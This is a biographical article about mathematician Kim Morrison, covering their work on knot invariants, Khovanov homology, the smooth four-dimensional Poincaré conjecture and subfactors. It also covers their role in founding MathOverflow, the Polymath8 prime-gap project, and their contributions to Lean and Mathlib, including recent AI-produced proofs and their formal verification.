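# Kim Morrison: from knot theory and MathOverflow to the Lean Focused Research Organization

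## Education and early research on knots and four-dimensional spaces, 1998 to 2009

Kim Morrison is an Australian-trained mathematician who co-founded the question site MathOverflow and worked for more than a decade on knots, four-dimensional spaces and operator algebras. They are now a senior research engineer at the Lean Focused Research Organization (Lean FRO), a nonprofit that has developed the software Lean since July 2023. Morrison's earlier papers appeared under the name Scott Morrison.

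Lean is a programming language and proof assistant. People write proofs in it as code, and the computer checks every logical step. Leonardo de Moura began it in 2013. A small part of Lean, the kernel, checks whether a finished proof is valid. The rest of the system helps people find proofs, and a bug there cannot cause a false proof to be accepted as long as the kernel is correct. Volunteers maintain Mathlib, a large shared library of mathematics in Lean. Formalization means rewriting a definition, statement or proof in a language that a proof assistant can check. A person must still judge whether the formal statement means what the mathematician intended, because the kernel checks only the proof.

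Morrison studied at the University of New South Wales in Sydney from 1998 to 2001 and graduated with first class honours in mathematics and the University Medal. Morrison then did a PhD at the University of California, Berkeley, under Vaughan Jones, who had discovered the Jones polynomial. This polynomial is a knot invariant, meaning a number or algebraic object computed from a knot that stays the same when the knot is deformed. Morrison finished in March 2007, and the dissertation won that year's Herbert Alexander Prize, according to Morrison's *Resume*.

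From April 2007 to June 2009 Morrison was a postdoctoral researcher at Station Q, Microsoft's research group in Santa Barbara. The group eventually hoped to build a topological quantum computer, which would store information in the way particle-like disturbances wind around one another, so that small local errors do little damage. Morrison's *Research statement* for a fellowship back at Berkeley described a field that ran from topology to condensed matter physics, in which former toy models for mathematicians had found uses in the laboratory. Years before taking up Lean, Morrison also wrote there that mathematicians should "all spend more time teaching computers interesting mathematics".

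### Diagrams for a quantum group

Morrison's thesis, *A Diagrammatic Category for the Representation Theory of U_q(sl_n)* (2007), partially answers a question of the mathematician Greg Kuperberg. The quantum group U_q(sl_n) is an algebra that deforms the symmetries of n-dimensional space by a parameter q. A representation is a vector space on which the algebra acts, and the maps of interest are the linear maps that respect this action. These maps soon become unmanageable when written as matrices, but they are easier to handle as diagrams. A strand stands for a representation, strands side by side stand for a tensor product, and a diagram read from bottom to top stands for a map. Stacking two diagrams composes their maps.

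For n = 2, the pictures are made of arcs that never cross. Exactly five pictures connect two points at the bottom to four at the top. The only rule is that a closed circle can be replaced by a factor of q + q⁻¹. These pictures and this rule are enough to describe every map between tensor powers of the two-dimensional representation.

For larger n, the strands carry labels from 1 to n − 1 and meet three at a time. Morrison showed that these graphs give every map between the fundamental representations and their tensor products. Different graphs can represent the same map, and the hard part is finding a complete list of rules for when they do. Kuperberg had found the list for n = 3. One rule removes a circle, another removes a two-sided loop, and the last replaces a square with a sum of two simpler graphs.

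Morrison's method was to keep only the symmetries of n-dimensional space that come from (n − 1)-dimensional space. Each representation then breaks into pieces, so a map between representations becomes a matrix of maps between pieces. Morrison worked out what this does to the graphs that depict the maps. A graph at level n becomes a matrix of graphs at level n − 1, and a combination of graphs is zero exactly when every entry of its matrix is zero. Since the lowest levels were already understood, one can work up from them to higher levels.

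Morrison's method produced three families of relations. The "I = H" relations equate two ways of joining the same four strands, up to a sign. The "square-switch" relations rewrite one type of square as a combination of squares of the other type. The "Kekulé" relations relate polygons with increasing numbers of sides, up to a limit that depends on n. Morrison proved that all of these relations hold and that there are no others of certain kinds, but could only conjecture that the list was complete. Kuperberg had proved completeness for n = 3 by counting diagrams, but Morrison had no such count for general n.

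*Webs and quantum skew Howe duality* (Cautis, Kamnitzer and Morrison, 2012) confirmed the conjecture. It derived all the relations using a second quantum group, which acts on the same space and commutes with the first. The known relations of the second group give the missing rules for the diagrams.

### Khovanov homology and its signs

In these years Morrison also studied a knot invariant that Mikhail Khovanov introduced in 1999. The trefoil, the simplest nontrivial knot, is enough to show how the invariant works.

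The usual drawing of a trefoil has three crossings. Each crossing can be removed by cutting both strands and rejoining the ends in one of two ways, so the drawing yields 2³ = 8 pictures, each made up of one to three separate circles. The pictures can be sorted into four groups by the number of crossings rejoined the second way. For the right-handed trefoil, the groups contain, in order, one picture with two circles, three with one circle each, three with two circles each, and one with three circles. If each circle is replaced by a two-dimensional vector space and the spaces within each picture are tensored together, the four groups have total dimensions 4, 6, 12 and 8.

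Switching the treatment of one crossing either merges two circles or splits one, and each of these events has a standard linear map. The four spaces thus form a chain in which any two consecutive maps compose to zero. The homology at each place is whatever the outgoing map sends to zero, modulo whatever the incoming map produces. For the trefoil the dimensions shrink to 2, 0, 1 and 1. With t marking the place in the chain and q marking a second grading, the result is

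Kh(trefoil) = q + q³ + q⁵t² + q⁹t³.

Setting t = −1 recovers the Jones polynomial, in one of its normalizations.

Unlike Jones polynomials, vector spaces have linear maps between them, which makes them worth the extra work. Suppose a surface in four-dimensional space has two knots as its ends. One can slice the surface into a movie in which each frame is a knot or a link (several loops tangled together). Each change of frame is elementary: a small rearrangement of the drawing, the birth or death of a circle, or a saddle where two strands reconnect. Every elementary change has its own linear map, and composing these maps gives the map for the whole surface.

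But one surface has many movies, and in Khovanov's original version, two movies of the same surface gave maps that agreed only up to sign. This ambiguity may not matter for a single surface, but it prevents adding the contributions of several surfaces, since f + g and f − g are different maps.

In *Fixing the functoriality of Khovanov homology*, Clark, Morrison and Walker removed the ambiguity. They divided each curve and surface into regions of opposite orientation, separated by seams, and gave each seam a preferred side. Morrison credited the Toronto mathematician Dror Bar-Natan with the idea that such seams might help. Changing the seams multiplies a picture by powers of a number ω with ω² = −1. Setting ω = 1 instead makes the seams irrelevant and recovers the old theory, including its ambiguity.

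The authors still had to check that the new signs were consistent. Scott Carter and Masahico Saito had listed the basic "movie moves" that connect any two movies of the same surface, fifteen in Bar-Natan's numbering. A general argument already guaranteed that the two sides of each move agree up to sign, so the authors only had to compare the signs. The comparison was still long and error-prone. The second version of the paper, from January 2008, withdrew an incorrect direct argument for the 48 variants of one move, though a separate argument still covered them. It also dealt with variants of another move that the first version had missed.

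### The Knot Atlas and its software

Eight pictures are manageable by hand, but a drawing with 80 crossings has about 10²⁴, too many for even a computer to list. Bar-Natan avoided listing them by building the knot one crossing at a time and simplifying the chain of spaces after each addition.

Bar-Natan's own program for the method, FastKh, was a demonstration, and Jeremy Green's Java version ran thousands of times faster. Both are part of KnotTheory`, a package for the mathematical software Mathematica from the Knot Atlas, an online catalogue of knots and their invariants. Morrison had written a paper with Bar-Natan in 2006 on a variant of Khovanov homology introduced by Eun Soo Lee, and the Atlas came to host code as well. With three coauthors, Morrison rewrote most of the outer layers of Green's program as JavaKh-v2, which became the package's default. The new version stored surfaces in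 less memory, could save its work to disk, and cancelled redundant terms in whole blocks instead of one at a time.

A companion function, FindSmallGirthOrdering, looks for a good order in which to add the crossings. Girth is the largest number of loose ends the half-built knot has at any stage, and the difficulty of the calculation depends on it far more than on the number of crossings. As a rule of thumb, the authors considered girth 12 fairly accessible, 14 possible with patience and good hardware, and 16 probably impossible.

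### The test of the Poincaré conjecture

They needed the faster program to work on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which holds that any smooth space with the topology of the four-dimensional sphere S⁴ is smoothly equivalent to S⁴. Topological equivalence requires a reversible map that is continuous in both directions, and smooth equivalence requires that the map also be smooth in both directions. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) gives the example y = x³, which is smooth and has a continuous inverse, but the inverse has no finite derivative at zero. One such map does not show that two spaces are smoothly different. An "exotic" sphere would have the topology of S⁴, but no reversible map between it and S⁴ would be smooth in both directions.

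*Man and machine thinking about the smooth 4-dimensional Poincaré conjecture* (2009), which Morrison wrote with Michael Freedman, Robert Gompf and Kevin Walker, called the problem the "last man standing" of classical geometric topology. Freedman had settled the topological version in 1982. The paper reported that experts leaned towards thinking the smooth conjecture false. There were many candidate counterexamples, but no invariant that might distinguish one of them from S⁴.

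Sylvain Cappell and Julius Shaneson described the candidates in 1976. For each integer m, they used a certain 3 × 3 matrix of integers to define a map from a three-dimensional torus to itself. They thickened the torus by an interval and glued the two ends together through this map, then cut out the neighbourhood of a circle and filled the hole in a different way. The result, Σ_m, has the topology of S⁴. Robert Gompf had shown in 1991 that Σ₀ is the standard sphere, but whether the others were also standard had been an open question for thirty years.

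The usual invariants for smooth four-dimensional spaces came from gauge theory, a body of equations from physics. Freedman and colleagues thought the two best-known families, Donaldson's and the Seiberg–Witten invariants, seemed poorly suited to spheres of this kind, so they turned the question into one about knots. The steps for Σ₁ are as follows.

1. Σ₁ has a description as a union of standard pieces called handles: one 0-handle, two 1-handles, two 2-handles and one 4-handle. Take away the 4-handle, which is a ball. What remains, B₁, has the ordinary three-dimensional sphere as its boundary.
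2. Each 2-handle contains a disk whose edge lies on that boundary. The two edges form a link L, and the two disks are disjoint. In the jargon, L is "slice" in B₁.
3. If Σ₁ is the standard sphere, then B₁ is the standard ball, and L must be slice there too.
4. Join the two loops of L by a band. This makes a single knot K, which bounds a disk in B₁ by the same reasoning.
5. If K bounds no smooth disk in the standard ball, then B₁ is not the standard ball, Σ₁ is exotic and the conjecture is false.

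They tried to show that a knot bounds no disk by using Jacob Rasmussen's s-invariant, a whole number that Khovanov homology helps to determine. Half of |s(K)| is a lower bound on the genus (the number of holes) of any smooth surface in the standard ball with K as its edge. A disk has genus zero, so a single nonzero s would have disproved the conjecture, along with the Andrews–Curtis conjecture in group theory. A value of zero would have been inconclusive.

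For many knots one can read s off the polynomial, which always has the form

Kh(K) = qˢ(q + q⁻¹) + Σ f_k(q,t)(1 + q²ᵏt), with k ≥ 2,

where the f_k have no negative coefficients. The trefoil's polynomial splits as q²(q + q⁻¹) + q⁵t²(1 + q⁴t), so s = 2, and the trefoil bounds no disk in the standard ball.

The authors did not know whether s could detect an exotic ball, even in principle. They hoped it could because the known definitions of Khovanov homology depend on drawings and coordinates in ordinary space. They admitted that a more abstract definition might one day show the approach to be useless.

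The link L had 222 crossings and a girth of about 24, which made it far too large for them to compute with. They looked for bands that would produce smaller knots and settled on three. K₁ bounds a disk in the standard ball for simple reasons, so it was useless as a test. The calculation for K₂, with girth 14, took 766 hours on a dual-core machine with 32 gigabytes of memory. Its polynomial was too large to split in every possible way, so they cut it in two and found 30 admissible splittings of one part. All 30 gave s = 0. A smaller knot with 39 crossings, from Σ₋₁, also gave zero. On K₃, with girth 16, the program ran out of memory after about two weeks.

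Six days after the paper first went online, Selman Akbulut posted a proof that every Σ_m is the standard sphere, which meant that the computation could only have given s = 0. The authors stopped work on K₃ and revised the paper, noting that Akbulut's result agreed with their calculation. Gompf soon proved that a larger family of Cappell–Shaneson spheres is also standard.

### From knots to four-dimensional invariants

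The strategy remained under study after its first candidates, but it did not find an exotic sphere. Manolescu (2022), in *Khovanov homology and four-dimensional topology*, still listed it as "not yet successful". Lecture notes by Manolescu include a section on its failure for Gluck twists, another classical source of candidates. A Gluck twist removes the neighbourhood of a knotted two-dimensional sphere from S⁴ and glues it back with a twist.

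The 2009 paper had also mentioned a more ambitious idea. One might define a version of Khovanov homology for a four-dimensional space itself, rather than reduce the space to one knot, and compare the result with that for S⁴. Freedman and colleagues warned that brute force would be nearly hopeless and that the comparison would need theory. In another *Research statement* from the Berkeley fellowship, Morrison proposed first making the maps for surfaces work in the three-dimensional sphere, then building an invariant of a four-dimensional space with a link in its boundary.

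Ten years later, Morrison, Walker and Wedrich (2019) did this for a family of theories that includes Khovanov's, in *Invariants of 4-manifolds from Khovanov-Rozansky link homology*. Their construction uses what they call lasagna fillings. To make one, they remove some small balls from the four-dimensional space and draw a surface in what is left. The surface meets the boundary of each ball in a link, and they label each ball with an element of its link's homology. The skein lasagna module is the group they get by adding fillings together and treating fillings as equal if they differ only by a calculation inside a larger ball. For the standard ball, this group is the homology of the link on the boundary.

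The construction adds up surfaces, so the old sign problem would have undermined it. The three-dimensional sphere, which is ordinary space plus a point at infinity, posed another problem. A surface can usually avoid the track of that point, but a deformation of the surface may have to sweep a sheet across it. The invariant makes sense only if this "sweep-around move" changes nothing. Unlike the fifteen movie moves, the move cannot be confined to a small part of the drawing, so Morrison and colleagues had to prove that it changes nothing for every tangle with two loose ends. In explaining their motives, they cited the 2009 strategy and said the new groups might lead to genus bounds in spaces other than the standard ball.

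While the paper was under review, Ciprian Manolescu and Ikshu Neithalath showed how to compute the invariant for spaces built from a ball and 2-handles. Morrison, Walker and Wedrich published a follow-up paper, *Invariants of surfaces in smooth 4-manifolds from link homology*, in 2024. Other topologists then used the lasagna module to distinguish compact orientable four-dimensional spaces that have the same topology but different smooth structures. Every earlier method of distinguishing such spaces had relied heavily on partial differential equations.

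### The disproof of December 2026

In six papers dated December 4, 2026, an internal model at the AI company OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. Exotic four-spheres exist.

The lead paper, *Exotic four-spheres detected by Khovanov homology*, uses the lasagna module. According to a Chinese-language report, 杨 (2026), *OpenAI 声称攻克四维光滑庞加莱猜想*, the model built surfaces from pairs of parallel tori with opposite orientations and showed that their classes in the module, with rational coefficients, are linearly independent. This is impossible in the standard ball, because with no link on its boundary, its module is the homology of the empty link, which has rank one.

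The 2009 test, as run, also could not have applied to the new spheres. According to 杨, they cannot be built from handles without using both 1-handles and 3-handles. Freedman and colleagues had worked from a description of Σ₁ without 3-handles. They suggested a variant for spaces that have them, using surfaces of higher genus in place of disks, but never ran it.

The next day, in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, Morrison (2026) wrote that the proof "follows a program that I had a hand in developing" and relies on the modules they had defined with Walker and Wedrich.

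Lean has checked a different proof, which counts nonabelian monopoles from gauge theory to show that one particular space is not smoothly equivalent to S⁴. GeekRadar cites a public build report in which Lean accepted the theorem with its standard axioms and no gaps. One counterexample is enough to refute the conjecture. The formal theorem does not cover the companion papers' further results, such as the existence of infinitely many exotic spheres.

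Morrison noted that the lasagna argument did not yet have a Lean proof, and joked, "so maybe it is nonsense!" They opened a public repository with a plan for formalizing the argument and some initial Lean code. They invited readers to use their AIs to work on the missing steps, and asked mathematicians who know the subject to correct the plan.

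## Subfactors, MathOverflow and the prime gap project, 2009 to 2020

Morrison returned to Berkeley in July 2009 for three years as a Miller Fellow. In July 2012 they joined the Australian National University (ANU) in Canberra as a Senior Lecturer, becoming Associate Professor in January 2016 and Professor in January 2020. In 2015 Morrison won the Medal of the Australian Mathematical Society and the Christopher Heyde Medal of the Australian Academy of Science. According to Morrison's 2015 *Statement on research activity*, the Academy awards the Heyde Medal in pure mathematics once every three years, to someone at most ten years past the PhD.

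Morrison's largest research project in these years was a classification of small subfactors, which they led for about a decade.

### Subfactors, index and principal graphs

John von Neumann introduced a kind of operator algebra for quantum mechanics. Such an algebra is called a factor if the only elements that commute with all the others are the multiples of the identity. The factors relevant here are infinite-dimensional, but they have a trace, which behaves like the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A subfactor is a factor N contained in another factor M. Its index is the dimension of M as a module over N, which is defined using the trace and need not be a whole number.

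Finite groups give the simplest examples. If a finite group G acts suitably on M, the elements of M that G leaves fixed form a smaller factor, whose index is the number of elements in G. A subfactor whose index is not a whole number cannot come from a finite group in this way, so it must encode some other kind of symmetry. Mathematicians wanted a list of small subfactors largely to find out what these other symmetries are.

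Since the trace can take any positive real value on suitable matrices, one might expect every index from 1 upwards to occur. Jones proved in 1983 that the only values below 4 are 4cos²(π/n) for n = 3, 4, 5 and so on, while every real number from 4 upwards occurs. For n = 3 and n = 4 the formula gives 1 and 2. For n = 5,

cos(π/5) = (1 + √5)/4 ≈ 0.809,

4cos²(π/5) = 4(6 + 2√5)/16 = (3 + √5)/2 ≈ 2.618.

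This is the square of the golden ratio φ ≈ 1.618, and it is the smallest index that is not a whole number.

The principal graph shows where such numbers come from. To build it, one starts with N as a module over itself, tensors repeatedly with M, and splits each result into irreducible pieces. Each piece is a vertex, and the edges show which pieces appear at the next step. If the graph is finite, the index is the square of the largest eigenvalue of its adjacency matrix, the table of which vertices are joined. A second graph starts from M, so the classification works with pairs of graphs.

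For index 2.618, the graph is a path of four vertices, which can be labelled 1, φ, φ, 1. At each vertex, the neighbours' labels add up to φ times the vertex's own label. The sum is φ = φ × 1 at each end and 1 + φ = φ × φ at each middle vertex. So φ is an eigenvalue of the graph, and its square is the index.

An index below 4 means an eigenvalue below 2. The only connected graphs that meet this condition are the paths, one family of forked paths, and three exceptional graphs known as E₆, E₇ and E₈. Jones, Adrian Ocneanu and others could therefore list all these graphs and then decide which ones come from subfactors. Every path, every second forked path, E₆ and E₈ do, but E₇ does not.

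This approach does not work above index 4. Jones's theorem excludes no index there, and at every index there is a subfactor whose graph is an infinite path. Even with those set aside, an enormous number of graphs remain, most of which belong to no subfactor. Izumi, Morrison and colleagues noted in *Subfactors of index exactly 5* (2014) that above 4 one can no longer separate listing the graphs from ruling them out.

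### Constructing the extended Haagerup subfactor

In 1993, Uffe Haagerup began classifying subfactors of index above 4 by listing the candidate graphs up to index 3 + √3 ≈ 4.732. His list had two infinite families and one extra pair of graphs. In one family, H₀, H₁, H₂, …, the graph Hₙ has a straight path of 4n + 3 edges before it branches. Over the next fifteen years, Haagerup and Marta Asaeda constructed subfactors for H₀ and for the extra pair, Dietmar Bisch eliminated the second family, and Asaeda and Seidai Yasuda eliminated every Hₙ from n = 2 onwards. That left H₁, which has seven edges before the branch and an index of about 4.377, the largest root of x³ − 8x² + 17x − 5. Numerical work by Ikeda suggested that a subfactor for H₁ existed, but nobody had proved it.

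In *Constructing the extended Haagerup planar algebra* (2009), Bigelow, Morrison, Emily Peters and Noah Snyder used Jones's planar algebras to prove that the extended Haagerup subfactor exists. An element of a planar algebra is a box with strings attached, and every way of joining strings in the plane without crossings is an operation. The planar algebra of any subfactor sits inside a larger, concrete one, whose elements are functions that assign a number to each closed walk on the principal graph. The team therefore only had to find the right function, S.

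1. S has 16 strings, so it assigns a number to every closed walk of 16 steps on H₁.
2. Joining two neighbouring strings of S must give zero, and turning S by two strings must multiply it by −1. The traces of S², S³ and S⁴ must also take particular values.
3. The authors cut the problem from 19 unknowns to 9 and solved some of the equations approximately with Newton's method. They then guessed the exact algebraic numbers behind the decimals. In the end, 21 numbers determined S.
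4. A computer checked the traces exactly, by multiplying matrices of up to 118 rows and columns.
5. The authors also gave a procedure that turns any closed diagram built from copies of S into a number. Oddly, it may have to add more copies of S before it can remove them. This procedure let them show that S generates an algebra of the right size.

In the fourth step, the matrix entries contained so many square roots that Mathematica spent more than a day trying to simplify S⁴ before the authors stopped it. They then rescaled the matrices so that every entry lay in a single number field. This left the traces unchanged, and the calculation for the powers of S took less than an hour on an ordinary computer of the time.

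The search for S was approximate, but the proof relies only on the exact check. Readers could repeat that check with a Mathematica notebook that came with the paper. The notebook has a separate test for each statement that rests on arithmetic, and the authors warned "intrepid readers" that they would have to read a short program to verify some steps. Settling H₁ completed Haagerup's part of the classification.

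### The classification up to index 5 and beyond

Jones, Morrison and Snyder (2013) summarized the next stage in *The classification of subfactors of index at most 5*. There are ten subfactors with index strictly between 4 and 5, two at each of five values, excluding those with an infinite path.

| Name | Index |
|---|---|
| Haagerup | (5 + √13)/2 ≈ 4.303 |
| Extended Haagerup | ≈ 4.377 |
| Asaeda–Haagerup | (5 + √17)/2 ≈ 4.562 |
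| 3311 | 3 + √3 ≈ 4.732 |
| 2221 | (5 + √21)/2 ≈ 4.791 |

To show that nothing else exists, a computer had to go through the graphs with largest eigenvalue between 2 and √5. There are infinitely many, so the program grouped them into families. A "vine" is a complete graph whose opening path can be made longer. A "weed" is an incomplete graph that can also grow at the far end. Eliminating the weeds required separate arguments.

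They used number theory for vines. If a subfactor has a finite graph, its index must be a cyclotomic integer, meaning a sum of whole-number multiples of roots of unity. Frank Calegari, Morrison and Snyder proved that for any vine, only finitely many lengths of the opening path meet this condition, and gave an explicit limit on the length, so a computer could check the remaining cases.

A person can check any one step of the graph search by hand, since it only involves eigenvalues and simple counting, but there are far too many steps to check them all. Jones and colleagues estimated that reaching index 5 took about 100 times the effort of covering Haagerup's range. They ran the search several times, on different computers and in different programming languages, which protects against an error in one program but not against a mistake in the method itself.

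At index exactly 5, Izumi and colleagues found only examples that come from a finite group and one of its subgroups. Afzaly, Morrison and Penneys took the last step in *The classification of subfactors with index at most 5¼* (2015), which counts standard invariants. A standard invariant is the full record of a subfactor's symmetry, and the graph is a summary of it. They found exactly 15 with index above 5 and at most 5¼, again excluding those that exist at every index. Two have index about 5.049, and the other thirteen have index 3 + √5 ≈ 5.236.

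Thirteen was surprisingly few. The index 3 + √5 is about 2 × 2.618, the product of two allowed indices, so one can try to build subfactors at that index from smaller ones. In 2013 Jones and colleagues had seen "signs of an explosion of subfactors at this index", but Zhengwei Liu then proved that there are only a few ways to combine the two pieces. The explosion happens instead at index 6, or 2 × 3, where there are infinitely many subfactors.

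The old search method had become too slow to reach 5¼. It built the same graph many times by different routes and then had to compare the copies. Narjess Afzaly, a PhD student at ANU, adapted a method of Brendan McKay's that avoids this. For each graph, a fixed rule selects which vertex or pair of vertices to delete. The program keeps an enlarged graph only if the rule selects exactly the part just added, up to symmetry. Each graph then appears only once, so the program doesn't have to compare copies.

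Afzaly wrote one program in C, and Morrison and David Penneys wrote another in Scala. Neither side read the other's code, and they compared the results wherever both programs could do the calculation. The programs were not fully independent, since both called McKay's program nauty to handle symmetries, and Morrison and Penneys wrote both versions of one filter. Readers could run the Scala search from a notebook supplied with the paper. The search took about 440 seconds on a laptop-class processor and examined 17,360 partial graphs. Without one early test for dead ends, it would have examined 239,710.

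The search took minutes, but much of the paper deals with the weeds that remained. One was a family of spider-shaped graphs with two adjustable lengths. Calegari and Guo proved a limit on one of the lengths, which reduced the weed to 56 vines. A computer then eliminated all but two graphs, which the authors ruled out by hand. Just above index 5.27, the search produced a weed that none of their methods could eliminate. The authors thought the program could go further, but they did not know how to handle the graphs it would find.

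### MathOverflow

In 2010 Morrison and a collaborator posted two number theory questions on MathOverflow, which Morrison had helped to start. A third mathematician took an interest and became a coauthor. "I know no number theory whatsoever," Morrison told the Simons Foundation for *The Global Math Commons* (2011), but they now had a number theory paper, very probably the one with Calegari and Snyder on cyclotomic integers.

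Morrison and two Berkeley graduate students, Anton Geraschenko and David Zureick-Brown, founded MathOverflow, which opened on 28 September 2009. The idea went back to a National Science Foundation grant held by the mathematician Sándor Kovács. Geraschenko had been thinking about how to pool mathematical knowledge online when Zureick-Brown pointed out Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions. A couple of months later, the developers of Stack Overflow launched Stack Exchange, a platform for building similar sites, and offered to host the first ones free. Ravi Vakil of Stanford advised the founders and supported the hosting. The founders announced the site on 14 October on the *Secret Blogging Seminar*, a group blog to which Morrison contributed, and within days it had about 3,500 visits a day.

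Questions on MathOverflow had to be specific, answerable and at research level. An upvote earned 10 points and an accepted answer 15. Users with 3,000 points could vote to close a question, and those with 10,000 could help delete one.

Morrison was one of MathOverflow's early moderators, and much of the early work was turning away discussions that were not about research. Mathematicians joined quickly and wanted to talk about everything that interested them. The moderators suggested they use their blogs instead, and users reasonably replied that they did not have one. Morrison thought that being strict had helped the site, because many mathematicians who considered Facebook and Twitter a waste of time could still be won over by a site devoted only to research.

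Morrison, Geraschenko and Vakil also made the case for the site in an opinion piece for the June 2010 *Notices of the American Mathematical Society*. In a later résumé, Morrison argued that the site helps people find the right expert for a deep technical question and is open to talented undergraduates in countries without a strong mathematical tradition. It also lets the public watch research as it happens.

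Greg Kuperberg, whose question Morrison had partly answered in their thesis, at first dismissed MathOverflow as "too Twitter-like", but by 2011 was calling it one of the most important websites for professional mathematicians. A post on the American Mathematical Society's blogs raised the concern that quarrels on the site might damage careers, and suggested that this was why many users stayed anonymous. Morrison had a doubt about the points, guessing that "hundreds of mathematicians" must see the scores and "flee in terror".

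Usage figures resolve only some of this. The site had about 10,000 visits a day in both 2011 and 2015, and about 18,000 by its tenth year. Between 2015 and the tenth year, new questions rose from about 30 to 45 a day, and preprints that cited or thanked the site rose from over 600 to over 1,700. Users had asked more than 100,000 questions by then. The Hive Index's *About MathOverflow*, an entry in a directory of online communities, now puts membership at roughly 170,000, though many of those members may no longer post. Research mathematicians clearly did use the site, but the figures don't show how many stayed away because of the scores, or whether an argument there ever led anyone to lose or miss out on a job.

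The free hosting left the site dependent on a company. In 2013 the Sloan Foundation gave US$8,000 towards software development and a nonprofit, MathOverflow Inc. Morrison became a founding member of its board. The nonprofit signed a contract with Stack Exchange that let the site join the company's main network while keeping its own identity, and the site moved on 25 June 2013. The founders also organized elections for new moderators so that the site would not depend on them.

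### The prime gap project

A few weeks before the move, a blog post by Morrison helped start another public collaboration. The twin prime conjecture is that infinitely many pairs of primes, such as 17 and 19, differ by 2. In May 2013 Yitang Zhang, then at the University of New Hampshire, proved the first finite bound, showing that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by less than 70 million.

Zhang's proof uses sets of whole numbers that mathematicians call admissible. The set {0, 2, 4} is not admissible, because if you add any whole number to all three members, one of the results is divisible by 3. The set {0, 2, 6} is admissible because no prime causes this problem. Zhang showed that one can shift any admissible set with 3.5 million members in infinitely many ways so that at least two members become prime. Those two primes can be no further apart than the smallest and largest members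 of the set, so anyone who found a narrower set of that size would get a better bound without having to understand the hard part of the proof.

Tim Trudgian used this to get below 60 million. On 30 May 2013 Morrison posted a bound of 59,470,640 on the *Secret Blogging Seminar*, in a post whose title began "I just can't resist". Others joined in, and Terence Tao proposed turning the effort into a Polymath project, in which anyone can work on a problem in public. Morrison says the post "germinated" what became Polymath8.

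The project then tried to modify Zhang's proof itself so that it worked with smaller sets. The Aperiodical, a mathematics blog, reported a provisional bound of 108,540 in June, and one of 60,744 by the 17th of that month (The Aperiodical, 2013). Morrison's own bound was out of date almost at once, but finding it had shown that outsiders could make progress. James Maynard later reached 600 by a different method, and a second phase of Polymath8 lowered the bound to 246, using sets of 50 numbers.

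It stayed there until 2026, when Stadlmann lowered it to 240. OpenAI proved a bound of 186 in a paper dated 30 August. Two other papers with weaker bounds followed within days. *A New Bound for Small Gaps Between Primes*, by Charton, Hong and colleagues, gives 212, and *Bounded Gaps Between Primes*, by Song and Yue (2026), gives 236. A group of three papers lowers the bound to 182, using sets of 39 numbers.

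OpenAI's paper comes with a Lean formalization, but Lean did not check the whole argument. The formal proof assumes numerical bounds, which a separate Python program verifies, and estimates for exponential sums, which rest on Pierre Deligne's theorems about equations over finite fields. According to MathWorld, Lean's kernel and a second checker, Nanoda, accepted the proof on those assumptions, and the Lean work for 212 did not fully prove its bound either. The formalization for 182 has similar assumptions and leaves out one further step.

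Morrison has since returned to the older bound as a benchmark problem for Lean. The formal statement in Morrison's *Bounded gaps between primes* is that for every n there are primes p < q with n ≤ p and q − p ≤ 246. Morrison writes in the notes that Mathlib has some estimates for counting primes but lacks the sieve methods needed for the proof.

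## The move to Lean and Mathlib, 2017 to 2025

Morrison's work on knots and subfactors had relied on long computer searches. Readers could often rerun the programs, but no proof assistant had checked the arguments around them. Morrison began formalizing mathematics in Lean in 2017, according to the Lean community's *Admin team* page. Volunteers created Mathlib that July.

In March 2019, Morrison explained in *Lean in the wild*, a chat thread that Hölzl began in 2018, how they would present Lean to other mathematicians. An article about a talk by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had described pure mathematics as being in crisis. Morrison agreed that the mathematical literature was in poor shape, but preferred to tell colleagues "this is fun". They admitted that Lean was not quite helpful yet, but said that it would soon be "an awesome tool" if people pitched in, and that anyone who paid no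 attention would end up a dinosaur.

Morrison also brought experience from MathOverflow to the Lean community. Some Lean users wanted to send everyone with a question to the community's own chat. Buzzard recalled that Morrison argued for answering questions on Stack Overflow instead, where newcomers were already looking.

### Category theory in Mathlib

Morrison's first large contribution to Mathlib was in category theory. A category consists of objects and arrows between them, subject to a few rules. *A User’s Guide to Category Theory in Lean* (2025) gives the example of groups, where the arrows are the maps that respect the group operation. Morrison's thesis studied another category, whose objects are representations of a quantum group. A theorem about all categories applies to both, so a library needs only one proof of it.

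A simplified definition of a category in Lean looks like this:

```
class Category (Obj : Type) where
  Hom : Obj → Obj → Type
  id : (X : Obj) → Hom X X
  comp : {X Y Z : Obj} → Hom X Y → Hom Y Z → Hom X Z
  id_comp : ∀ {X Y : Obj} (f : Hom X Y), comp (id X) f = f
  comp_id : ∀ {X Y : Obj} (f : Hom X Y), comp f (id Y) = f
  assoc : ∀ {W X Y Z : Obj} (f : Hom W X) (g : Hom X Y) (h : Hom Y Z),
    comp (comp f g) h = comp f (comp g h)
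```

- `class Category` introduces the structure, and `Obj` is the collection of objects. Once someone has shown that groups form a category, the word `class` lets Lean find that fact again without being told.
- `Hom` takes two objects and gives the collection of arrows from the first to the second.
- `id` gives each object X an arrow from X to itself.
- `comp` joins an arrow from X to Y and an arrow from Y to Z into one from X to Z. The curly brackets mean that Lean works out X, Y and Z from the arrows. If the ends do not meet, Lean reports an error.
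- `id_comp` and `comp_id` require that composing with an identity arrow changes nothing.
- `assoc` requires that when three arrows follow one another, it doesn't matter which two one joins first.

Anyone who wants to use the structure must supply the first three items and prove the rest.

On 4 June 2018, in *a PR for category theory*, Morrison (2018) asked how much to submit at once. The options ranged from only the definitions of categories and the maps between them to a worked example with limits. Two hours later Morrison posted just the first few definitions. Johannes Hölzl, one of the people Morrison had asked for guidance, agreed that definitions were the right place to start. Other volunteers commented on duplicated variables and capital letters in names.

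Formalization forces choices that a textbook can skip, such as how to define an isomorphism. An arrow f from X to Y is an isomorphism if some arrow from Y back to X undoes it, and mathematicians treat "f is an isomorphism" as a statement that is true or false. In *category theory PR* (2018), the thread about this submission, a new user named Ned Summers asked why Morrison had instead defined it as a package that contains the inverse arrow.

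Reid Barton replied that a proof of a true-or-false statement in Lean does not keep the inverse, even though f has only one. Using it later would require recovering it with the axiom of choice, which is usually less convenient. Morrison's definition makes the inverse directly available, and adding the word `nonempty` gives the true-or-false version. Buzzard objected that the name `is_Isomorphism` suggested a true-or-false statement under Mathlib's conventions. Patrick Massot agreed, but pointed out that the submission had not yet been revised.

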